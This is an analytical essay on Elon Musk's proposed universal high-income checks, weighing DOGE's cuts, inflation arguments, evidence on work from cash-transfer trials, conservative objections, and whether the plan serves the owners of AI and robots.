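DOGE affected poor Americans mostly by cutting the staff who serve them. The Social Security Administration, which supports retirees, disabled people and some of the poorest elderly, set out to cut about 7,000 of its 57,000 jobs. National Memo's *Trump And Musk Have Wrecked Social Security In Two Months* (2025), a partisan article drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes serious disruption to the agency's service. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Both agencies would probably have to help run a universal payment.

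The cuts also put people out of work. *Musk Says He Got “Carried Away” With DOGE Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 260,000 federal workers left their jobs, though many of them accepted buyouts or retired early.

The most serious harm was abroad. DOGE led the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for food, medicine and schooling in poor countries. In June 2026, Representative Ro Khanna told Musk that the aid cuts might cause 14 million deaths by 2030, including those of 4.5 million children under five. Musk had just called him "such an evil liar," according to Raw Story's *'Your cuts did this': Elon Musk skewered over deaths tied to DOGE*.

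Khanna's figure of 14 million additional deaths comes from a peer-reviewed study in *The Lancet* that compared death rates across 133 countries over two decades. Where USAID had spent heavily, overall death rates were 15 percent lower than otherwise expected, and death rates among young children were 32 percent lower. The study then projected deaths to 2030 with and without the cuts. The estimate has a wide range, from about 8 million to 20 million. It would be too high if USAID spent more in countries whose health was improving for other reasons, which is possible. The projection also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money.

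Musk disputes that assumption. In his July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that "zero" people had died, because the State Department had taken over the funding and private donors such as the Gates Foundation could have covered any gaps. If those donors failed to, he said, they were "equally responsible." The New Republic's *The Real Reason Elon Musk Keeps Insisting DOGE Cuts Killed “Zero” Kids* counters with a running tally of hundreds of thousands of deaths. The tally relies on models, since nobody is collecting death certificates for this purpose. The economist Paul Krugman sides with Khanna and cites field evidence as well as models.

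The true number is very uncertain, but zero is not believable. The State Department kept some programs, but USAID handled roughly $40 billion a year, several times what the Gates Foundation spends, and a patient whose HIV drugs run out cannot wait for a new donor to organize deliveries. This is a reason to ask for details when Musk says a transition will be "bumpy," though it does not bear directly on checks for Americans.

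### The DOGE dividend

In February 2025, James Fishback, who runs the investment firm Azoria Partners, proposed on X that the government return 20 percent of DOGE's savings to taxpayers as a "DOGE Dividend." Musk replied that he would "check with the president." Trump soon said his administration was considering it, but Congress never passed it.

Fishback started from Musk's original target of $2 trillion in savings, according to Axios' *Musk says he'd look into DOGE stimulus checks* (2025). Twenty percent of that is $400 billion, or about $5,000 for each of 79 million households. Smaller savings would reduce the payment proportionally.

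| Savings | 20 percent share | Payment per household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion (original target) | $400 billion | $5,063 |
| $1 trillion (February 2025 target) | $200 billion | $2,532 |
| $215 billion (DOGE's final claim) | $43 billion | $544 |
| $110 billion (itemized claims) | $22 billion | $279 |
| $55 billion (claimed in February 2025) | $11 billion | $139 |

Even $544 is a high estimate, because it assumes DOGE's claims are accurate. The government also had no spare money to hand out, having run a $1.8 trillion deficit the year before. Fortune (2025) expected pressure to put all the savings toward reducing that deficit.

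Barrington thinks the dividend makes Musk's later call for checks less abrupt, and it does show that Musk was open to mailing people money while he was cutting budgets. But the dividend's purpose was nearly the opposite of the universal high income's. Only households that paid more in federal income tax than they received in benefits would have qualified, which would have left out about 40 percent of Americans, NDTV reported. A programmer who had lost her job to AI and owed no income tax would have received nothing. Fishback argued that qualifying households would save the money or pay off debts, so the checks would not raise prices. He also thought the rule would "incentivize labor force participation," according to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Mulls $5,000 Checks For Taxpaying Americans Using DOGE 'Savings'*.

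### The charge of inconsistency

Barrington opens the article with the charge that Musk's call for Treasury checks is "directly contradicting his DOGE cost-cutting crusade," but later says the matter is more complicated.

Musk's older statements about inflation strengthen the charge. GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Blames Excess Government Spending for Inflation* reports that in November 2024 he blamed inflation on excess government spending and described all such spending as taxation. By that reasoning, checks of $50,000 for every adult would be a tax of $13.5 trillion a year. The IEA article on his monetarism recounts that he also shared videos of Milton Friedman, whom he called "the best," and quoted Friedman's line that "Inflation is made in Washington because only Washington can create money." He praised another clip, in which Friedman attacks the idea of a free lunch, as "wise words from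 a true genius." In 2026 Musk proposed to pay for the checks by creating money "in the database," which sounds like the infinite money computer that was a scandal in 2025.

Musk could answer that the two positions concern different economies. In 2025, workers and factories were mostly busy. When the government hired a consultant or bought a truck, it took that labor or steel away from someone else, so extra spending mainly pushed up prices. In the economy he forecasts, robots could make another truck whenever somebody had the money to buy one, so extra spending would mainly increase output. Friedman's theory allows for both cases, so a person could consistently favor cutting spending in the first economy and increasing it in the second.

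There is good evidence that Musk thinks this way. In the July 2026 interview in which he recommended the checks, he also said the government still needed to "take a close look at spending," and he did not seem to see any tension between the two.

He could also say that he objects to agencies and contractors more than to payments. He complained to Minton Beddoes that money meant for Africa was going to a consulting firm in Washington, and said DOGE had wanted to send it directly to the recipients. Checks from the Treasury would need few staff and no consultants. The position is reasonable, and Friedman himself proposed a guaranteed minimum income to replace much of the welfare system. But it does not help with inflation, because a dollar sent to a household can raise prices at least as much as a dollar sent to a consultant.

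Neither answer explains why DOGE chose the cuts it did. Raw Story reports roughly $60 billion in foreign aid cuts, which was less than 1 percent of a year's federal spending and far too little to noticeably affect American prices.

### When to switch from cutting to paying

If spending is harmful now and harmless later, the government needs some way to tell when later has arrived. Musk's own condition, that output must outrun money, suggests a test. With steady velocity, the amount of new money the government could send out in a year without raising prices is roughly

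money supply × (output growth − money growth from other sources).

In late 2026 the result was negative, because the money supply was already growing faster than output, even without checks. If output grew 15 percent and other money growth stayed at 5.7 percent, there would be room for about $2.2 trillion in checks, or $8,100 per adult. One good quarter would not be enough, because people would expect the checks to continue.

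Other signs that should appear around the same time are flat or falling prices despite low Federal Reserve interest rates, and factory robots idle for lack of customers. In late 2026, however, prices were still rising and companies were competing for chips and electricity.

Even optimistic forecasts imply a wait. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described an extreme scenario in which AI does most knowledge work and American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, according to *马斯克反思白宫往事，称美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. GDP would then grow about 7 percent a year from 2025, which leaves very little room for new money beyond what banks already create.

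Musk has not named a test like this. He came closest in the July interview, when he said that there would be deflation "provided" the government created money more slowly than output grew. He gave no threshold for this condition and did not say how long it would have to hold or who would judge whether it had been met. In late 2025 he guessed that output would start growing faster than the money supply in about three years. Yet his April 2026 post recommended the checks in the present tense and set no condition for starting them.

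His experience at DOGE also suggests that the switch would be hard to reverse. After leaving Washington, he called the government "basically unfixable" in a podcast interview, transcribed in Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast*. In October 2026 he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that almost nobody in authority "actually wants to reduce spending," and that anyone who tries makes a lot of enemies. Allen (2026) reports in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* that he again said only AI and robots could solve the national debt. Musk is probably right about the politics. Federal agencies asked to keep many of the offices that DOGE had planned to give up, and voters would object far more strongly to losing a check that everyone received, even if the robots fell behind schedule and prices rose sharply.

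## Free-market and conservative objections: work, dependence and state power

Reason doubts that AI will make jobs vanish. Its main objection to Musk's checks is that if AI destroys some jobs and creates others, a large check would give people a reason to stay home just when they need to move to the new jobs. The magazine cites "a pretty robust finding" that people who get unconditional cash work less, and may stop altogether if the payment is generous enough.

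### How a payment can reduce work

Economists divide the effect of such a payment on work into two parts. The first is the income effect: people with more money usually want more of most things, including free time. Someone who works 50 hours a week to pay the rent might work 40 if a check covered part of it. The second, the substitution effect, comes from taxes. If the government takes half of each extra dollar, an hour of overtime buys half as much, so people give up less by going home.

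A universal check has only an income effect on work, because a recipient who takes a job keeps the whole check. The taxes that fund it can add a substitution effect by making work less rewarding. A 64 percent sales tax, which would roughly pay for $50,000 checks, would reduce what an hour's wage buys by 39 percent. Unemployment benefits discourage work more than a universal check of the same size, because people lose them when they find a job. Reason's objection is therefore stronger against a program that pays only displaced workers.

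Cash can discourage people from working, but it can also help them work, for example by paying for child care or a car repair. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### The American trials

The best American evidence comes from a trial run by the nonprofit OpenResearch and partly funded by Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $30,000. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them got $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020. The others got $50 a month.

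Employment was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who got the larger payment, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned roughly 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care or looking for work.

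Some supporters of cash payments hope the money will let people hold out for better jobs. In this trial, $1,000 a month made spells without work last 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8, but the jobs people found were no better. That supports Reason's argument, though the delay is fairly small. Recipients in their twenties seem to have cut back on work more than older ones. That finding is tentative, but if it is right, payments would most discourage work in the age group whose hiring AI has hurt most.

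*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned payments at random and published employment results. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, which seems to contradict Reason. But half of these trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average they lost more than a third of their participants before the end. In the four largest, the payments lowered employment by an average of 3.2 points.

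| Trial | Recipients | Monthly payment | Change in employment (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 for one year | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | up to $400 for nine months | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 for three years | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | about $450 for two years | −5 |

The Los Angeles result deserves less weight than its size suggests, because 55 percent of the original participants dropped out of the surveys.

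Advocates read the pilots differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 of them and concludes that cash strengthens employment, with full-time work rising substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. But the review mixes randomized trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. Many pilots ran during the recovery from the pandemic, when full-time work was rising anyway, so an increase without a control group is weak evidence that the cash caused it.

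### Germany and Alaska

Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Basic Income and Labor Supply* that giving people in Germany 1,200 euros a month for three years had no effect on employment. A small shift toward part-time work could have been chance. According to CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income*, the trial followed 122 recipients, who all lived alone and already had incomes of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month. With only 122 recipients, the trial was probably too small to rule out a drop as small as the American one.

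Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its invested oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 since the mid-1990s. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on employment, though the share of Alaskans working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

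Their explanation is that people spend the dividend locally and businesses hire more staff to serve them. They calculate from earlier research that the income effect alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 points and the extra spending should have raised it by 1.0. Other economists, who compared Alaskans with one another, found that larger dividends lead people to work less. Both results could be right, because that comparison leaves out the extra hiring. Musk could not count on the same hiring, because businesses in the economy he predicts would meet extra demand with robots.

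### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1978, the American government ran its own trials of a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as people earn more, like the net benefit in Widerquist and Rossbach's study. Moffitt (1981) reports in *The negative income tax* that, on average, a family with no income got roughly the poverty line, which was $6,191 for a family of four in 1977. Each dollar of income reduced the payment by 50 cents, so the payment reached zero at an income of $12,382.

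Husbands worked about 1 to 8 percent fewer hours than those in the control group, and single mothers worked 12 to 28 percent fewer. The results for wives ranged from almost no change to a drop of 55 percent, though Moffitt suspected that the highest figure was a fluke. Most men did not change their hours. Most of the drop among men came from a few who went without a job for longer.

The experiment in Gary, Indiana, came closest to testing Reason's argument about timing, because local steel mills laid off many workers soon after it began. As the economy recovered, families who received the payments went back to work more slowly than families who did not. Moffitt thought the recipients were probably using the money as unemployment insurance.

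Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, cast doubt on the Gary result because the two groups of families there had differed from the start, so the random assignment had probably failed. But they found larger effects elsewhere than most economists had accepted. They recovered paper records from a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba and restored many families whom earlier researchers had left out of the New Jersey data. Women's employment fell by 17 to 26 percent in Manitoba and New Jersey. Men in Manitoba, Denver and Pennsylvania worked 6 to 10 percent less.

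These numbers include the effect of a 50 percent tax rate, which Musk's checks would not have. They also come from two-parent families in the 1970s, when many wives were second earners.

### From $1,000 a month to $50,000 a year

In the larger North American experiments, people who got cash usually worked somewhat less, so Reason is mostly right about the direction of the effect. But "pretty robust" is too strong for its size, which ranges from nothing in Alaska to a reduction of a fifth or more among some women in the 1970s. None of these programs paid enough to test whether people would stop working altogether.

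A temporary payment probably reduces work less than a permanent one, because people know they will need their jobs again. Moffitt reports that in the Seattle and Denver experiment, families promised five years of payments cut their work substantially more than those promised three. Permanence may matter less than theory predicts, though. People who get money for only three years should in theory save about 90 percent of it, but recipients in the OpenResearch trial spent nearly all of it as it came, much as they might have spent a permanent income.

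The best evidence on large sums comes from lottery winners. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American winners, who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' earnings fell by about 16 cents per dollar received. If these rates held for a $50,000 check, someone who earned $40,000 a year would earn $8,000 less at the OpenResearch rate and $26,000 less at the lottery rate. This crude calculation suggests that a universal high income would reduce work far more than the pilots did.

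A permanent check for everyone might also change how people view not working, as Corinth and Mayhew point out. The only evidence on attitudes from the OpenResearch trial comes from a companion paper, summarized on the economist Sarah Miller's page *New Research*, which found some signs that recipients came to see work as *more* important. But recipients still lived among people who worked, so the trial may not show how a universal payment would affect attitudes.

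In *Will AI Make Us Wonderfully Prosperous?*, the libertarian writer Jeffrey Tucker imagines paying $100,000 a year to each of 20 million displaced workers, at a cost of $2 trillion, and asks why any of them would take a job. That is a good question about this program, because workers who gave up the payment for a $60,000 job would be worse off. If everyone received the payment, the same job would leave them $60,000 better off before tax, but the program would cost more than 13 times as much.

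Tucker also argues that pandemic payments led to "fraud, demoralization, and inflation." He is partly right about inflation. The fraud was worst in unemployment benefits, largely because criminals could pose as jobless workers. The Government Accountability Office estimated those losses at $100 billion to $135 billion. A universal payment would be less vulnerable to this kind of fraud because people would not have to be unemployed to qualify.

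### Whether less work would matter

Musk could answer all this by saying that people will not need to work. An article in the conservative Washington Examiner makes the similar point that "jobs exist to make us prosperous."

This answer works for the economy Musk predicts, because if a robot can cook as well and as cheaply as a person, the country loses almost nothing when the cook stays home. It works poorly for the years before robots can do such jobs. If an electrician retires at 50 on a federal check, somebody else has to wire the data centers, and if a nurse does, patients wait longer. The checks would then reduce output while the new money increased demand.

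Even now, people gain something by working less. Vivalt and colleagues observe that recipients showed by their choices how much they value time away from work. The cost to everyone else is mainly lost tax revenue, about 4 cents for each dollar paid out in their trial. That loss would be higher for a program that included well-paid people, who pay more tax.

### Who could stop the checks?

The conservative commentator Justin Haskins told Musk that the checks were "one of the worst ideas you've ever had" and warned that they would expand federal power over ordinary Americans. Richard Heart, an internet personality, feared that the government could withhold payments for political reasons. The Washington Times carried both replies.

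American history gives Heart some support. In 1954 Congress ended Social Security pensions for people deported for past membership in the Communist Party. Ephram Nestor, who had paid into the system for 19 years, lost his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the law five to four, holding that workers have no property right to future benefits. In April 2025, federal officials added more than 6,000 living immigrants to Social Security's list of dead people to push them to leave the country.

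Courts sometimes protect recipients. In 2020 the Internal Revenue Service refused to send pandemic checks to prisoners, although the law did not exclude them, and a federal judge ordered it to pay. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting them off. These protections help when an official breaks the law, but they would not have helped Nestor, because Congress had changed the law.

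Alaska tried to limit politicians' discretion by law. According to Jones and Marinescu, voters created the state's fund partly to keep legislators from spending all the oil money. The law sets the dividend using a formula based on five years of investment returns and divides it equally among applicants. Residents generally qualify after living in the state for a year, but people imprisoned by the state for a felony during the previous year do not. Yet in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the amount each year regardless of the formula.

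That veto cut everyone's payment equally, which suggests that Haskins's worry and Heart's need different remedies. Equal payments under simple rules make it hard to punish one person. A federal law could add a permanent appropriation, a short list of grounds for stopping a check, and a rule that payments continue during an appeal. These protections would not stop Congress from cutting everyone's check or promising a larger one before an election. Only a constitutional amendment could do much to prevent that, but it would also make mistakes in the formula very hard to fix.

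The power the checks would give the government also depends on what they replace. Welfare offices already decide whether poor people have looked hard enough for work. Economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner argue in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that unconditional payments need less of this surveillance, and that a guaranteed income makes it easier to leave a bad employer or partner. A universal check could therefore give people on welfare more freedom from officials.

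Haskins has a stronger case for people who now live on wages. A worker who falls out with one employer can look for another, but if machines took nearly all the jobs, 270 million adults would depend on the Treasury for their income.

### Purpose without a job

The Vigilant Fox, a conservative account on X, replied to Musk that no check can replace the purpose people find in work, according to The Washington Times. Musk said much the same in Dubai in 2017.

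Unemployed people are less satisfied with life than people with jobs, but they have usually lost both an income and a role. The classic study, in the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s, could not separate the effects of these losses. After the textile mill closed, villagers borrowed fewer library books despite having more free time, and they lost their sense of time, but they had also become very poor. Marie Jahoda, one of the researchers, later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company, status and a shared purpose as well as a wage.

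Later research has better separated the effect of income from the effect of having a role. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, whose work Economics for Inclusive Prosperity cites, gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others a similar amount of money without work. Paid work improved mental health much more than money alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working without pay. Refugees in a camp have little else to do, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

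Kasy and Lehner tested a job guarantee in the municipality of the old Marienthal mill. Almost all the long-term unemployed people who were offered a job took it. Their incomes rose by only 153 euros a month, but they reported much more structure, social contact and purpose. A check that replaced only their wages would probably have done less for them.

Cash alone has had mixed effects on well-being. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, found that the German payments improved mental health and life satisfaction, and recipients reported more purpose in life. In the OpenResearch trial, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. The German payments were larger relative to recipients' previous income, at about half to all of it, which may explain part of the difference. The German results are encouraging about the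 effects of money, but they provide little evidence about life without work because most recipients kept their jobs.

In Manitoba, families worked less, and Riddell and Riddell found that the families were happier and more satisfied with their marriages. Women also took part in more social activities. Choosing to work less, often while a spouse still has a job, seems very different from losing a job.

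Part of the harm of unemployment also comes from falling short of what others expect. A German study found that unemployed people become much more satisfied with life when they reach retirement age, though they are no busier than before. This supports Musk's case, because nobody would feel like a failure for lacking a job that hardly anyone had. Retirees live much as he imagines, on a federal check and without a job, and many enjoy it. But they have usually had a career and made a circle of friends, while a 22-year-old who never found a first job would have to build a life without either.

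### What conservatives would do instead

Reason favors letting people adapt without a new payment. Tucker blames high unemployment on wage rules, union privileges and other controls, so he wants freer labor markets. Without a minimum wage, more people could find work, but if machines pushed the market wage down to $1 an hour, a job would not pay the rent.

George Rasley, the editor of the website ConservativeHQ, fears "a new government-dependent class" and would keep the government out of the payments. In *A Radical Solution To The AI Driven Unemployment Problem*, he suggests requiring any AI or robot that displaces a worker to "adopt" the worker's family and replace the lost income, which in practice the machine's owner would pay.

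Suppose a company spends $64,600 a year on a worker with a $60,000 salary and can replace her with software that costs $20,000. Under Rasley's rule, the company would pay $80,000 for the software and her lost salary, so it would keep her unless the software also increased the company's output. A new competitor that had never employed anyone would pay only $20,000 and could drive the older company out of business, and everyone the older company had adopted would then lose that income. Rasley says he is just "spit balling," and his plan would also have the problems of any payment limited to displaced workers.

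Other conservatives prefer to subsidize wages. The Earned Income Tax Credit already adds to the pay of many low earners, and studies have found that it brought more single mothers into work. A subsidy could make a job at $1 an hour pay enough to live on, but people would still have to find an employer. If machines did nearly everything, someone would have to invent jobs so that people could qualify for the subsidy.

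Cash payments also have a long history of support on the right. Milton Friedman championed the negative income tax, though James Tobin, an economist on the left, supported it too. Munnell recalls in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that Congress was very reluctant to enact it. President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 but died in the Senate. In 2016 the conservative writer Charles Murray proposed replacing Social Security, Medicare and the rest of the welfare system with a universal grant of $13,000 a year, including $3,000 for health insurance.

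Friedman and Murray wanted their payments to replace other welfare programs, which Musk has not proposed. A negative income tax keeps the cost down when the guaranteed income is set at the poverty line, as in Widerquist and Rossbach's estimate, but it works badly when the guarantee is high. If the guarantee were $50,000 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, everyone who earned less than $100,000 would receive money. That includes most American adults, and the rest would have to fund the payments.

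## The charge that the proposal serves the owners of AI and robots

Critics suspect that the checks would serve Musk as well as their recipients, since few people would gain more than he would if AI and robots replaced human labor. Semafor called a universal high income "the least he can do," given what he will earn once Tesla's Optimus robots start taking people's jobs. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat who has introduced a bill for a basic income pilot, doubted that tech billionaires support such payments out of charity, telling Semafor, "It's out of business."

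### What Musk owns

At the end of 2025, Musk held 413 million Tesla shares and options on another 304 million, together 20.3 percent of the company, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*. Tesla has also promised him about 424 million more shares if it meets a series of targets. He would collect them all only if Tesla deployed a million robots and a million driverless taxis, raised its profit more than 24-fold and reached a market value of $8.5 trillion, up from about $1 trillion, according to a news article that Tesla filed with regulators. The award would then be worth about $1 trillion. Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* reports that about 75 percent of shareholders voted for it and that Musk could vote his own shares.

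His stake in SpaceX is worth more. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the rocket company took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which already owned X, in February 2026. Musk owned about 42 percent of the combined company when he posted in April, according to Fortune. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) reports that he could also receive more than 1.3 billion new shares, worth about $760 billion if SpaceX hits its highest targets. A billion of those shares depend on a market value of $7.5 trillion and a colony of a million people on Mars, according to Fortune (2026). The rest depend partly on enormous data centers in space.

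Forbes estimated Musk's fortune at $823 billion in early April. On June 12, SpaceX's first day on the stock market, the estimate rose to about $1.1 trillion, DW reports. It later fell below a trillion, but *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that it had recovered by October. Forbes put it at $890 billion on December 1, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), and Bloomberg's index put it above $900 billion two days later, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). In the month before December 1, rises of only 2 percent in SpaceX's share price and 3 percent in Tesla's made him $22 billion richer.

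### Customers for the machines

Guy Berger's question about who would buy all the extra output also underlies one version of the charge, that AI companies need the checks to keep their customers. Robert Reich, labor secretary under President Clinton, asks the same question in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) and complains that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have offered "nothing" as an answer. That is a little unfair to Musk, who had proposed federal checks three months earlier. Knight thinks AI leaders do see the problem and want a basic income partly to keep up demand.

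Fast Company's *When AIs become consumers* compares the owners of AI and robots with Henry Ford, who understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. But Ford could not have made money by selling cars to his own workers. When he doubled wages to $5 a day in 1914, he had about 14,000 workers and was making more than 200,000 cars a year, so nearly all his customers worked for somebody else. The raise paid off mainly because fewer workers quit.

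The same arithmetic applies to the checks. If Tesla paid $20,000 in tax and the recipients spent all of it on one of Tesla's robots, the company would get its $20,000 back but would have given up a robot. In practice, recipients would spend most of the money elsewhere. Owners as a group gain from the checks only if someone else pays for them, or if the owners' machines would otherwise stand idle.

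The charge is more serious for Musk's version than for most others because he wants to fund the checks with new money. If output fell short, prices would rise and people's dollars would buy less. Musk's wealth is mostly in shares, which usually keep more of their value than cash does when prices rise. If the machines really were idle, though, the checks would help both owners and recipients, which seems hard to object to.

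### Calming people down

Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* lists Musk's proposed checks among several ideas from billionaires "anxious to defuse a populist revolt." Its best evidence for this motive is Amodei's warning that if the rich do not support a good tax on AI wealth, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." Musk may well have the same worry, but the article quotes nothing like this from him and does not show that he does.

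A promise of future checks can also calm people without costing anyone anything. Another AI founder, Tamay Besiroglu, offered basic income as reassurance about lost jobs, then was too busy to answer questions. The New Republic describes the idea as "an easy way to dismiss worries" about those losses. Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint about Musk in December 2025, asking how a young nurse with children would buy food after losing her job, and when unemployed young people would get their free housing. He added that Musk had helped elect a president who was cutting health care and food aid. Common Dreams reports that Musk spent more than $270 million on that election.

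A government can have this motive and still do people a lot of good. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions, largely to win workers away from the socialists. The socialists kept gaining votes, but these programs still exist in Germany.

### Forecasts and share prices

Peter Earle suspects that Musk has a financial interest in the forecast itself. He writes in The American Spectator that Musk's interests depend more and more on the "perceived inevitability" of the AI transformation. The timing fits this suspicion, since Musk posted about two weeks after news broke that SpaceX had filed to go public. Fortune (2026) later wrote that SpaceX was "selling a story alongside the stock," but was referring to Mars. All of this evidence is circumstantial. Enthusiasm about AI would raise the value of the shares Musk already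 has, but it would not be enough to earn him his pay awards, which also require results such as delivered robots.

Taken literally, Musk's forecast should discourage investors. Earle points out that people buy shares for future profits, which are hard to sustain when everything is abundant and prices collapse. Suppose Tesla can build a robot for $10,000 and sell it for $30,000. If rivals can build one for the same amount, they will undercut Tesla until the price is close to $10,000, and buyers will save most of the $20,000 that would have been profit.

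Investors often pay about 25 times a company's yearly profit for its shares. At that ratio, a Tesla worth $8.5 trillion would need to earn $340 billion a year. It could earn that by selling 17 million robots a year at a profit of $20,000 each, but if competition cut the profit to $500 per robot, it would have to sell 680 million.

Investors who pay such prices must therefore expect either that something will stay scarce and Tesla will own it, or that Tesla will make large profits before rivals catch up. Both beliefs are reasonable, but neither fits well with Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. This suggests that his shareholders expect much less abundance than he does, or expect it much later, but it doesn't show that he is insincere.

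Sridhar Vembu, a founder of the software company Zoho, replied to Musk's post that enforcing existing antitrust laws "would be sufficient for prices to drop," according to Business Today's *Sridhar Vembu challenges Musk’s no-inflation claim, calls ‘Universal High Income’ dystopian* (2026). In an earlier post, reproduced in *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, he said the real question about a "magical AI" that did all the work was who owned it and whether monopolies could charge rent for it.

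Vembu was wrong to think Musk expects prices not to fall, since Musk keeps predicting deflation. But Vembu was right that competition would determine how the gain was split between buyers and shareholders. With strong competition, people without work would need a smaller check, but they would still need one.

### A check compared with a share of the profits

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all the income that production generates, roughly equal to GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is probably not the main cause, since, as Reich notes, returns to labor were already weak before it arrived, but it could push the share much lower.

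If a warehouse that pays $600,000 a year in wages replaces its whole staff with robots that cost $300,000 a year, the robot maker gets $300,000. The warehouse's owner keeps the other $300,000 until competitors do the same and cut their prices. The workers lose their $600,000 whether or not prices fall. Across the whole economy, each percentage point of income that moves from employees to owners is about $310 billion a year, or more than $1,100 per adult. Most adults would get little of it back as shareholders, because the richest tenth of households own roughly 90 percent of the shares held by American households.

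A check gives people some of the income from AI and robots without changing who owns the machines. The economist Noreena Hertz made this objection in January 2026, before Musk's post but after he had predicted a high income at an investment forum. Hertz (2026) calls the idea "socialism from above" because the owners keep the means of production and everyone else gets an allowance.

Suppose Ana receives a $50,000 check each year, while Ben owns shares that pay him $50,000 a year in dividends. The table shows what each would receive after ten years if prices stayed the same, Congress never raised the check, and dividends rose as fast as owners' total income.

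| Output after ten years | Ana's check | Ben's dividends if owners still get half of all income | Ben's dividends if owners get 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $50,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Doubled | $50,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Ten times as large | $50,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |

In the last row, Ana lives as well as she did at the start, but Ben has up to 18 times her income. He can also sell his shares, borrow against them or leave them to his children.

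But Ben takes more risk. If competition wiped out profits, as in Earle's puzzle, his dividends would vanish, while Ana would still get her check. Fast growth might also delay his dividends, because companies would put their profits into new factories first.

If prices fell as fast as output rose, Ana's $50,000 would buy ten times as much in an economy ten times as large. But Musk wants the checks partly to prevent falling prices. If the checks did that, Ana would fall behind unless Congress kept raising her payment. Congress could tie the check to GDP, which would make it behave much like a share. The government could still take it away more easily than a share, as it did with Ephram Nestor's pension, because it must compensate owners when it takes their property. Several politicians and AI companies have proposed giving citizens actual stakes.

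Even real shares might not give people any control. SpaceX has special shares with ten votes each, and Musk holds most of them. According to a letter criticizing this arrangement, quoted by Fortune (2026), it would give him 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity, so nobody could fire him without his own vote. Musk himself told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it, and people who would live among those robots could reasonably want a strong influence too.

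### What people could still bargain with

Much of workers' power has come from their ability to refuse to work. Governments have also needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Britain gave all adult men the vote in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War. If machines did the work and the fighting, and most taxes came from the machines' owners, a strike by people living on government checks would do little harm to anyone.

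They would still have their votes, and voters can protect a payment that everybody gets. Two years after the governor's veto in Alaska, voters elected a successor who promised to restore the full oil dividend, but the legislature never paid everything he had promised. Owners would also have far more money to spend on politics, as California's billionaires had in the vote on Proposition 40.

Oil-dependent countries are the closest thing to a test. Their governments can pay people without taxing them much, and political scientists have often found them less democratic than similar countries without oil, though some dispute that oil is the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. If Norway is the right guide, Americans would do better to settle their claim on AI's profits while employers and the government still need them. Hertz also thinks waiting would be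 a mistake. In her essay, which the Dhaka Courier reprinted, she says expecting today's AI owners to share their wealth later is like expecting Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state.

People in other countries would have even less to bargain with. If robots in Texas replaced garment workers in Bangladesh, the federal checks Musk proposes would go only to Americans, and the Bangladeshi workers could not vote in American elections. Hertz notes that AI company leaders have said very little about who would pay to support everyone else.

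### Does Musk's motive matter?

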